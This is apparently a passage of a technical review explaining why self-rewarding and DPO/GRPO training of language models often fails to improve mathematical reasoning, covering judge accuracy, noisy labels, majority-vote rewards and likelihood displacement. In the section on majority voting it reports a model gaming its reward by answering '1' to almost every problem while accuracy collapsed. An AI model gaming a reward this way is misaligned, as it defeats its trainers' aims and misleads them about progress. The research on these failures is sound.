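Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $a$, and its judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $q$. Then the accuracy among accepted answers is

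$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,q}$$

If half the answers are right ($a = 0.5$) and the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers ($t = 0.9$) and 60 per cent of wrong ones ($q = 0.6$), filtering raises accuracy among the accepted answers from 50 to 60 per cent. A judge that accepts 90 per cent of both right and wrong answers leaves accuracy unchanged. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones ($q > t$), filtering lowers accuracy.

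To improve itself, a model needs a judge that accepts right answers to a problem more readily than wrong answers to the same problem. People often summarise this condition by saying that a model can improve itself only where it judges better than it generates, which is close but not exact. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and judges correctly only 80 per cent of the time could still reach 97 per cent by filtering.

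Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from several families, using 128 answers to each question. With almost every method of judging, the smallest models, including Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap on GSM8K and MATH, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models did have a positive gap. On trivia questions the gap was close to zero at every size, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check its answer against. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent of these questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added less than a percentage point.

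Sudoku is a more surprising case, because checking a completed grid is in principle far easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from their own verdicts, while the 72B model went from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent. A model can therefore be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in principle.

Two more results from Song and colleagues bear on self-rewarding training. When they asked models for scores from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score, which leaves few differences to rank by. When they repeated the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7B to 72B, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The share of problems that a model solved at least once in many samples also fell. Song and colleagues suspect that the models settled on wrong answers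 to some problems because they could not recognise rare correct ones.

Newer models specialised in mathematics have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on 500 pairs of solution steps, where guessing would score 50 per cent. With three worked examples in the prompt, the 7B model chose the better step in 57.2 per cent of pairs and the 72B model in 73.4 per cent. Training the models on about 4,200 judgements written by OpenAI's o1 raised these figures to 92.8 and 95.6 per cent. The test is probably easier than real grading, because Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which o1 and a separate reward model agreed.

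### How wrong labels weaken the update

The cost of a poor judge can be worked out for DPO. Take a pair with one right and one wrong solution, and let

$$g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{right}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid x)$$

be the direction that most quickly raises the right solution's log-probability relative to the wrong one's. Differentiating the DPO loss gives a step, before multiplication by the learning rate, of

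$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad h = \Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$$

At the first update the model equals its reference, so $h = 0$ and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. The step is $+\tfrac{\beta}{2} g$ if the judge chose the right solution and $-\tfrac{\beta}{2} g$ if it chose the wrong one. If the judge ranks the pair correctly with probability $p$, the expected step is

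$$p\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g - (1-p)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g = (2p-1)\,\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g$$

A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore gives 60 per cent of the push that perfect labels would give, and one that is right 55 per cent of the time gives 10 per cent.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Expected first update, relative to perfect labels | Pairs needed for the same signal relative to noise | Reward margin where training settles |
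|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1× | no limit |
| 80% | 0.6 | about 3× | 1.39 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100× | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The third column follows because each step is as large as before, and wrong steps cancel right ones only on average. The number of pairs needed to detect the signal grows as $1/(2p-1)^2$. The last column concerns the end of training. If similar pairs keep arriving with conflicting labels, the average loss is lowest when the model's implied confidence in the right solution equals $p$, which happens at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A model that memorises individual pairs can exceed this margin.

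The formula also overstates how much the judge's feedback helps, because it covers only mixed pairs, which have one right and one wrong solution. If a model solves a problem 60 per cent of the time, 48 per cent of randomly drawn pairs will be mixed. In the other 52 per cent, both solutions are right or both are wrong, and ranking them teaches the model about style or method but not which answer is correct. Over all pairs, the net push from an 80 per cent judge would therefore be 0.29 times that from perfectly ordered mixed pairs.

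The same factor holds for GRPO if the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. In that case, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) proved in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, flipping each right-or-wrong reward independently with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is again 0.6 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

### Errors that add up

The derivation assumes that the judge's errors are random. Random errors push the model in different directions on different prompts, so they largely cancel over a big batch. But a judge that favours long answers makes the same kind of error on every prompt, and those errors add up. The model then learns to write long answers as reliably as it learns anything else, and more data strengthens the effect.

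Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 636 mathematics problems, changed the rewards in various ways, and compared the direction of each resulting update with that produced by correct rewards. They measured similarity using a cosine corrected for sampling noise, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
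|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards with random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by a rule based on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards with random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by a rule based on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | – | 0.98 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. The length-based rule penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Random flips at a rate of 31 per cent only weakened the update, but the same number of length-based flips turned it slightly away from correctness.

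The last row is evidence against the first explanation. An ordinary learned reward model, with no access to the answers, gave an update in almost the same direction as a checking program would. But that result covers only a single update at the start of training. As training goes on, the model produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. This seems to have happened in Ivison and colleagues' extended run, where AlpacaEval scores kept rising while GSM8K scores fell.

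### Changing only the ranking

If the ranking is at fault, better rankings should improve the model's mathematics even when the rest of the training stays the same. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. They trained the pretrained Llama 3 8B for two rounds with DPO plus Pang and colleagues' extra term, and ranked the answers in three ways: by the scores of a public reward model, ArmoRM, by majority vote among the model's own answers, and by whether they matched the known answers.

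| Source of the ranking | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Known answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |

On GSM8K, replacing the reward model with known answers raised the score by 14 points, more than the whole gain from training with the reward model. The runs differed in other ways, however. For instance, the majority-vote run included problems written by a model and gave more weight to pairs with a clear majority, though it still reached 62.6 without the weighting. ArmoRM, on the other hand, had the advantage of having been trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. On logic puzzles, where it had no such advantage, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 11.6 per cent before training, 11.3 after training with ArmoRM, and 17.0 after one round with majority votes.

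Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model instead. They trained four reward models, in two sizes and on two preference datasets, and ran PPO with each on the same prompts.

| Reward model's training data | Reward model's size | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 13B | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 70B | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| Mixture of six datasets | 13B | 51.0 | 25.7 |
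| Mixture of six datasets | 70B | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The UltraFeedback rows fit the first explanation, since a more capable judge improved mathematics by 5 points and chat by only 0.6. Ivison and colleagues draw that conclusion from the experiment as a whole, but in the mixture rows mathematics improved by half a point and chat by 5.9. Averaged over both datasets, the larger reward model helped chat slightly more. General measures of a judge's quality can also mislead. The 13B mixture model had the best score of the four on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but produced the worst mathematics score.

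In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of label quality. They reversed a growing share of the preferences used to train a reward model, ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers with it, and ran one round of DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 held up when few labels were reversed but dropped markedly when many were. This broadly agrees with the derivation but does not test the factor $2p-1$, because the reward model can average out some of the label noise before DPO.

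In the same study, ranking by known answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7 to 63.0 in a single round. Ranking by two learned reward models did nearly as well, at 62.2 and 62.8. Tu and colleagues had trained both models on solutions whose labels they checked against reference answers. A learned reward model can thus replace the checking program if it was trained to judge correctness.

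Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the judge, by having it compare individual steps. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares every pair. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen response and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected response. The solution then continues from the winner. Over three rounds, the 7B model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.3 to 55.7 with step comparison, while with whole-answer grading it rose from 51.9 to 53.1. The 72B model's average rose from 55.9 to 60.6 with step comparison and fell from 57.1 to 55.8 without it.

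Two of the six benchmarks are small competitions where one problem moves the score by 2.5 points or more. Without them, step comparison gained 2.6 points for the 7B model and 1.3 for the 72B model, while whole-answer grading gained 0.9 and 0.2. Step comparison still has a modest advantage, but this may not all come from the judge, because the method also trains on single steps instead of whole solutions. The model's judging ability also came partly from o1's judgements and, indirectly, from a large set of human labels on solution steps.

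### Learning from the majority answer

Prasad and colleagues' majority-vote result seems to undercut this explanation. On both GSM8K and MATH, their model scored within a point of one trained on known answers, even though its training used no supplied answers and no rankings from an outside judge.

Their method samples eight solutions to a problem and counts the final answers. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. The first round skips problems where fewer than half of the solutions agree. Voting works because there is usually one right answer and many ways to go wrong, so mistaken solutions tend to disagree with each other. It does not require finding the error in a solution, as a judge reading that solution would have to. Across their datasets, the correlation between an answer's share of the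 vote and its accuracy was about 0.8. The majority vote therefore tracks correctness and succeeds for the reason the first explanation gives, but it refutes the stronger claim that a model cannot obtain such feedback from itself.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each unlabelled test problem, rewards those that match the majority, and trains with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH500, close to the results of training on the true answers to the same problems. After training, its average single answer was more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Llama 3.1 8B also improved, from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH500,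 so the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

The AIME result is puzzling, because at the start the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the individual rewards were nevertheless correct. Suppose that of 64 answers, ten agree on a wrong number, four are right and fifty are scattered. The majority label is wrong, but the fifty scattered answers rightly get no reward, so 78 per cent of the rewards are correct. Yet all ten rewarded answers are wrong and the four right ones go unrewarded, so high reward accuracy can't by itself explain why the model improves.

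Wilson and colleagues offer a better account. All problems in a batch update the same parameters, and in their measurements less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own label. The updates from wrong majority answers differed from problem to problem and cancelled out, while those from right majority answers shared a direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of those problems.

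Training on true answers still worked better over a longer run. After 20 updates of Qwen3-4B-Base, majority labels raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by 23.7 points, and true answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with majority labels, compared with 9.9 with true answers. Majority labels mostly taught the model to give, on the first attempt, the answer it already gave most often.

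### When the majority entrenches errors

The clips problem shows how voting can go wrong. Three of the eight attempts reached 72, and the other five gave either 24 or 144. One of those two wrong answers must have received at least three votes, so 72 could at best tie. If all five wrong answers had been different, 72 would have won with its three votes.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this in terms of a vote margin, the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. More sampling makes the majority vote more likely to settle on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 65 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote over nine samples is right 83 per cent of the time, and a vote over 65 samples is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If it gives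 the right answer only 35 per cent of the time, the same votes are right 17 per cent and less than 1 per cent of the time.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward, becomes more common through training and wins the next vote by a larger margin. In the extreme, a model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, which is the share of problems whose answer is 1. A program that checked the model's answers against the correct ones would not have rewarded the wrong answers.

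The obvious precaution is to learn only from clear majorities, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also proposes, but this leaves fewer pairs to train on. Prasad and colleagues varied the share of votes an answer needed before they used the problem, and measured how much more often the chosen solutions were right than the rejected ones. Multiplying this accuracy margin by the number of pairs gives the net number of pairs that favour the right answer.

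| Votes required | Pairs | Accuracy margin (points) | Net pairs favouring the right answer | MATH after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | about 1,200 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | about 1,100 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | about 1,000 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | about 500 | 14.8 |

The first three settings have nearly the same net number of useful pairs, and the score rises as the misleading pairs disappear. The labels are cleanest at 70 per cent, but so few problems remain that the model barely improves on its starting score of 14.5. The problems that drop out are mostly ones where the model is uncertain and has the most to learn. Zuo and colleagues also found smaller gains on hard problems. Their 1.5B model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH500 and 17 on the hardest.

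Correct labels don't guarantee progress either. Tu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B the same way as Qwen2.5-7B, with pairs ranked by known answers, and its average score rose from 25.4 to 25.7.

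## Second explanation: the training prompts and the base model

The second explanation is that the prompts in self-rewarding training seldom asked for mathematics, that the model seldom produced a correct solution to rank, or both. In either case, better rankings can do little for mathematics. Developers can easily replace the prompts, but changing the base model means going back to an earlier stage of training.

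### Prompts with little mathematics

Yuan and colleagues attributed the smaller MT-Bench gains in maths, coding and reasoning to their Open Assistant prompts, which include few reasoning tasks. This bias carried over into later rounds because the prompt-writing model generated each new prompt from eight examples, six from the Open Assistant set and two from its own earlier output. Yuan and colleagues proposed adding seed prompts from more varied datasets but did not try it.

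Ivison and colleagues ran a closer test. They kept the four reward models from their PPO runs and changed only the prompts, using GSM8K training problems, mathematical prompts collected from various datasets, or 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback. With the GSM8K problems, both 70B reward models brought large gains on the GSM8K test, and the best run's score rose from 46 to 62 per cent.

The prompts probably account for only a small part of those 16 points. Training the same starting model on 60,908 general UltraFeedback prompts, with one of the 70B reward models, had already raised its score to 58, leaving only 4 points unexplained. Those 4 points could be chance, because all the reported GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 problems and a sampling error of about 3.5 points.

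Mathematical prompts also did little good with a poor reward model, because the reward model still has to tell right answers from wrong ones. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse GSM8K results with either set of mathematical prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. Two of the other reward models did poorly on the collected mathematical prompts, which were unlike anything in their training data.

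Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve mathematical performance without losing general ability. They pooled 20,000 mathematical prompts, 20,000 coding prompts and the UltraFeedback prompts, and drew 60,908 from the pool.

| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts (%) | GSM8K, mixed prompts (%) | All 11 benchmarks, UltraFeedback prompts | All 11 benchmarks, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
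| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Averaged over the four reward models, the GSM8K score did not change, and the overall average fell with each model. Ivison and colleagues suspect that UltraFeedback was already varied enough, and that the extra mathematics and code displaced other useful prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the reasoning average fell from 60.8 to 40.6 with the mixed prompts. They report only that the mixture did not help there, and a 20-point fall in a single run may have another cause.

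A prompt's difficulty matters as well as its subject. To train their mathematics models with GRPO, Alibaba's researchers kept only problems that a fine-tuned model had solved in two to five of eight attempts (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*).

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how the difficulty of training problems affects reinforcement learning under controlled conditions. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model occasionally solved, consistently extended the range of problems it could solve, while training on problems it had already mastered did not. Whether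 a prompt is useful therefore depends on what the base model can already solve.

### Whether alignment only changes style

Because win rates rose on most kinds of task but not on mathematics and logic, Yuan and colleagues also suggested that their training mainly helps models "better utilize their existing knowledge".

This resembles a broader claim from *LIMA* (2023), the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment, and *LIMA* used only 1,000, with varied prompts and answers in a consistent style. The hypothesis would explain why chat improves more than reasoning, because chat scores depend heavily on style and a new style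 adds no mathematical ability.

However, style and accuracy are hard to separate, because a change of format can raise a mathematics score without adding any mathematical knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the stylistic part of what alignment changes and adds only that part to an unaligned model. In one example, the model then began its answer with "To find", worked through the problem in steps, and got it right more reliably. Ivison and colleagues also noticed that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to write out their reasoning when given a mathematics problem, which may explain why PPO did better on reasoning.

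Other evidence goes against the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models fine-tuned on mathematics and multi-step questions learned the right style after about 100 examples, but their reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. Reinforcement learning followed a similar order in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), where early training mostly changed formatting, and 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a little fine-tuning on form alone prepared a one-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning, which then improved its reasoning.

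Some of this disagreement comes from loose definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a measurable quantity, roughly the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help. On this measure, pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training makes it reachable with a much shorter program. Needing many fine-tuning examples therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the examples may only make an existing ability easier to reach.

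The strong claim that alignment teaches only format looks wrong for reasoning. A more plausible, weaker claim is that how much a short round of training can improve reasoning depends on what the base model can already do. If so, the same training should produce very different gains on different base models.

### The same round of DPO on Qwen and Llama

Tu and colleagues made this comparison. They had each base model write eight solutions to every problem in the MATH training set, then trained it with one round of DPO on pairs of those solutions. Their most successful way of choosing pairs used a learned reward model to score each solution by its weakest step. It also used wrong solutions with high scores as rejected responses, so that the model being trained could not learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

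| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics benchmarks, before DPO (%) | 56.7 | 25.4 |
| Same average, after DPO (%) | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| MATH500, single answer before DPO (%) | 64.2 | 21.6 |
| MATH500, majority answer of eight before DPO (%) | 74.6 | 27.6 |
| MATH500, at least one of eight correct before DPO (%) | 87.8 | 48.2 |
| MATH500, single answer after DPO (%) | 75.8 | 21.6 |

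The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also improved, from an average of 49.0 to 54.1 with its best method, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Llama solved almost half of the MATH500 problems at least once in eight attempts, 27 points above its single-answer score. Qwen's gap was slightly smaller, at 24 points. If the training problems were similar, thousands of them would have given a usable pair, so Llama would have had correct solutions to learn from.

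The majority votes are better evidence. Voting added 10 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama, which suggests that Qwen's most common answer was more often right even when its single attempt failed. One round of DPO then raised the accuracy of Qwen's single answers to about the level of its earlier majority vote. Llama's correct solutions were more often isolated successes. Some may have reached the right number through faulty steps, and training on pairs built from them would help little on new problems.

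Llama also needed more preparation than Qwen, which followed a step-by-step format when prompted. Tu and colleagues first had to fine-tune Llama on DeepSeek-V3's solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems. After that, format probably did not hold Llama back during DPO. But the DPO pairs also came from MATH training problems, whose solutions Llama had just been trained on, so it may have had less to gain.

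### What each model had seen before

The published figures don't clearly support the usual explanation that Qwen had seen more mathematics than Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about a quarter of Llama 3's training mixture was mathematical and reasoning text, which is nearly 4 trillion of roughly 15 trillion tokens. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 18 trillion tokens but no share for mathematics. Qwen2.5's training data includes that of Qwen2.5-Math, which exceeds a trillion tokens.

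The kind of mathematics probably matters more than the amount. Yang and colleagues filled their corpus with exam questions and had models extract, refine and invent question-and-answer pairs, so it contained a lot of text that looks like solved problems. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final stage of Llama's pretraining. When its researchers added the GSM8K and MATH training sets as an experiment, the 8B model's scores rose by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, but those of the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, barely changed.

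Qwen had probably also seen some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2 per cent of problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark from 2025, neither model reproduced any. Part of Qwen's advantage on MATH500 may therefore come from memorisation, and a round of DPO could make memorised answers easier to retrieve.

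Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of it in either model on Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's score on that benchmark rose from 20.6 to 25.9, while Llama's fell from 13.6 to 12.9. Qwen's gain is only about 14 problems, so the evidence is weak, but it agrees with the results on the other benchmarks.

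### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

A weak base model limits RLVR as well as preference training, even though RLVR's reward is correct by construction. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) reports negligible gains from applying a recipe developed on Qwen to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. One problem was that the model did not follow instructions reliably, so the checking program had trouble finding its answers. Training worked better when it started from the instruction-tuned version and moved from medium to hard problems.

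In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same 8,000 or so mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama barely improved on most tests and got worse on GSM8K. It typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

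They then tried to fix Llama with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that usually continues next-token prediction on a more selective body of text. The full version used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages that a larger Llama model had cleaned up, and another 20 billion that included worked solutions. Before any reinforcement learning, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 30.5 to 56.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 7.4 to 25.8 per cent on MATH500. After reinforcement learning, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

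Smaller experiments showed that the choice of text mattered. With 20 billion tokens from each, one collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains during reinforcement learning and another led to almost none. Long worked solutions helped but made reinforcement learning unstable. More mid-training also helped. Versions trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on ordinary tests before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion version did better afterwards.

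*OctoThinker* is strong evidence that the base model matters, but not that Llama could have caught up without help. The best-performing version was trained on long solutions distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models, and some of its training data came from problems much like those in the benchmarks.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this difficulty by using artificial problems, which let them control all the training data. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and varied the share of pretraining that used a second setting, always in problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining or less, the models did not transfer their skills to it. With 1 per cent, they could solve even its 20-operation problems. In a separate test with a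 fixed amount of compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems.

Mid-training doesn't always need a stronger model's solutions. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models first trained on several of their own solutions to each GSM8K problem, using different strategies. They generally did better after reinforcement learning than models that skipped this step. But the benefit can be small when the base model is already strong. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning to mid-training gave Llama 3 8B higher rewards in later training, and more steps generally helped more. The same approach raised the average score of the pretrained Qwen3-8B only from 35.7 to 36.6 per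 cent.

### Strong models that stalled and weaker ones that improved

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried self-rewarding training on a strong mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, using mathematical prompts. Three rounds of grading its own answers barely changed its scores. Tu and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on pairs labelled by known answers, and its MATH500 score rose from 64.8 to 74.8. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the self-graded model had already been fine-tuned and started higher. Even so, good prompts and a capable base model were evidently not enough without good feedback.

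A weaker base model doesn't rule out progress either. Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rounds of SFT and DPO, and the resulting model scores 84.5 per cent on GSM8K. Prasad and colleagues raised the pretrained Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score by 23 points in two rounds of training with known answers. Tu and colleagues used the same kind of labels, but their Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 47.4 to 48.6.

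Those two base models are closely related, so the difference must come largely from the training. Tu and colleagues took their DPO prompts from MATH alone, and their Llama model had already been trained on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. They also used the plain DPO loss, while Prasad and colleagues added Pang and colleagues' extra term for the chosen solution.

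## Third explanation: the DPO loss can make correct solutions less likely

The plain DPO loss falls whenever the log-probability gap between the correct and the incorrect solution widens, even if the correct solution becomes less probable. The third explanation is that this happens often in mathematics, so a model can train on perfectly labelled pairs without becoming more accurate.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

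Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution both start with a log-probability of −20. After some training, the correct one has fallen to −25 and the incorrect one to −40. Their changes since the reference model are −5 and −20, a gap of 15, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 15) = -\log\sigma(1.5) = 0.201$$

The loss started at 0.693, so by this measure training is going well. Yet the correct solution has become about 150 times less probable. The loss would be the same if the correct solution's log-probability had risen to −15 and the incorrect one's had fallen to −30.

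Lin and Han (2026) argue in *Surgical Post-Training* that a relative loss suits subjective tasks such as creative writing, where one answer only has to be better than another. They argue that reasoning has right and wrong answers, so training should make the right one more probable in absolute terms. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because a mathematics problem also has many correct solutions in different words. A solution with a log-probability of −20 appears about twice in a billion samples, so a fall in its probability alone hardly affects accuracy, which depends on the total probability of all correct solutions. The fall becomes harmful if it spreads to similar correct solutions and the lost probability goes to wrong ones.

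### Why both solutions can become less probable

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the chosen response falls. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change to the model's parameters raises each one fastest. To a first approximation, one DPO update changes the log-probabilities by

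$$\delta_c \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big), \qquad \delta_r \approx C\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ is large when the same parameter change raises both responses. If $\|g_c\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 9$ and $g_c \cdot g_r = 5$, the chosen response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both fall, but the gap widens by $3C$, so the loss goes down.

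The chosen response becomes less likely whenever the inner product exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports both conditions in mathematics. It compares solutions to MATH problems with film reviews and with Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The updates for chosen and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH, where the incorrect solutions also consistently had larger gradients than the correct ones. This is the most direct evidence that the problem is worse in mathematics than in chat.

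Training can also make the imbalance worse. Improbable text tends to have a large gradient, so as an incorrect solution becomes less probable, its gradient can grow and account for more of the combined update.

### Solutions that share most of their steps

Correct and incorrect solutions often have similar gradients because they share so much text. In the clips problem, a correct solution might read "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72." An incorrect one might read "In May she sold 48 × 2 = 96 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 96 = 144."

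Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analysed a simpler case, in which two responses differ by one token in the middle. The tokens before the difference keep their probability because they follow identical text in both responses, so the loss's upward and downward pushes on them cancel. At the point of difference, the chosen token becomes more probable. The shared tokens after it become less probable in the chosen response if the model was more confident of them there than in the rejected response. In the clips problem, this would make "Altogether she sold" less likely to follow the correct step.

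The longer the ending that the two responses share, the more probability the chosen response loses. The team tested this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the correct answer became more probable. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct answer became less probable, and its probability fell further when "based on my judgement" was added to both.

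Lin (2025) argues in *MDPO* that rejecting a whole solution also penalises the correct steps before the first mistake. The cancellation just described prevents this only if the chosen solution begins with the same words, and two independently sampled solutions usually don't.

Shared wording is only a rough guide, however. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict which groups would make the chosen responses less probable. A measure of how similarly the model represents the two responses internally did. They add up the model's internal vectors over every position in a response, giving $H_c$ and $H_r$, and calculate

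$$H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Chat data can therefore also make chosen responses less likely, depending on the preference pairs.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

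They showed both kinds with one-word answers to a single prompt. They first trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

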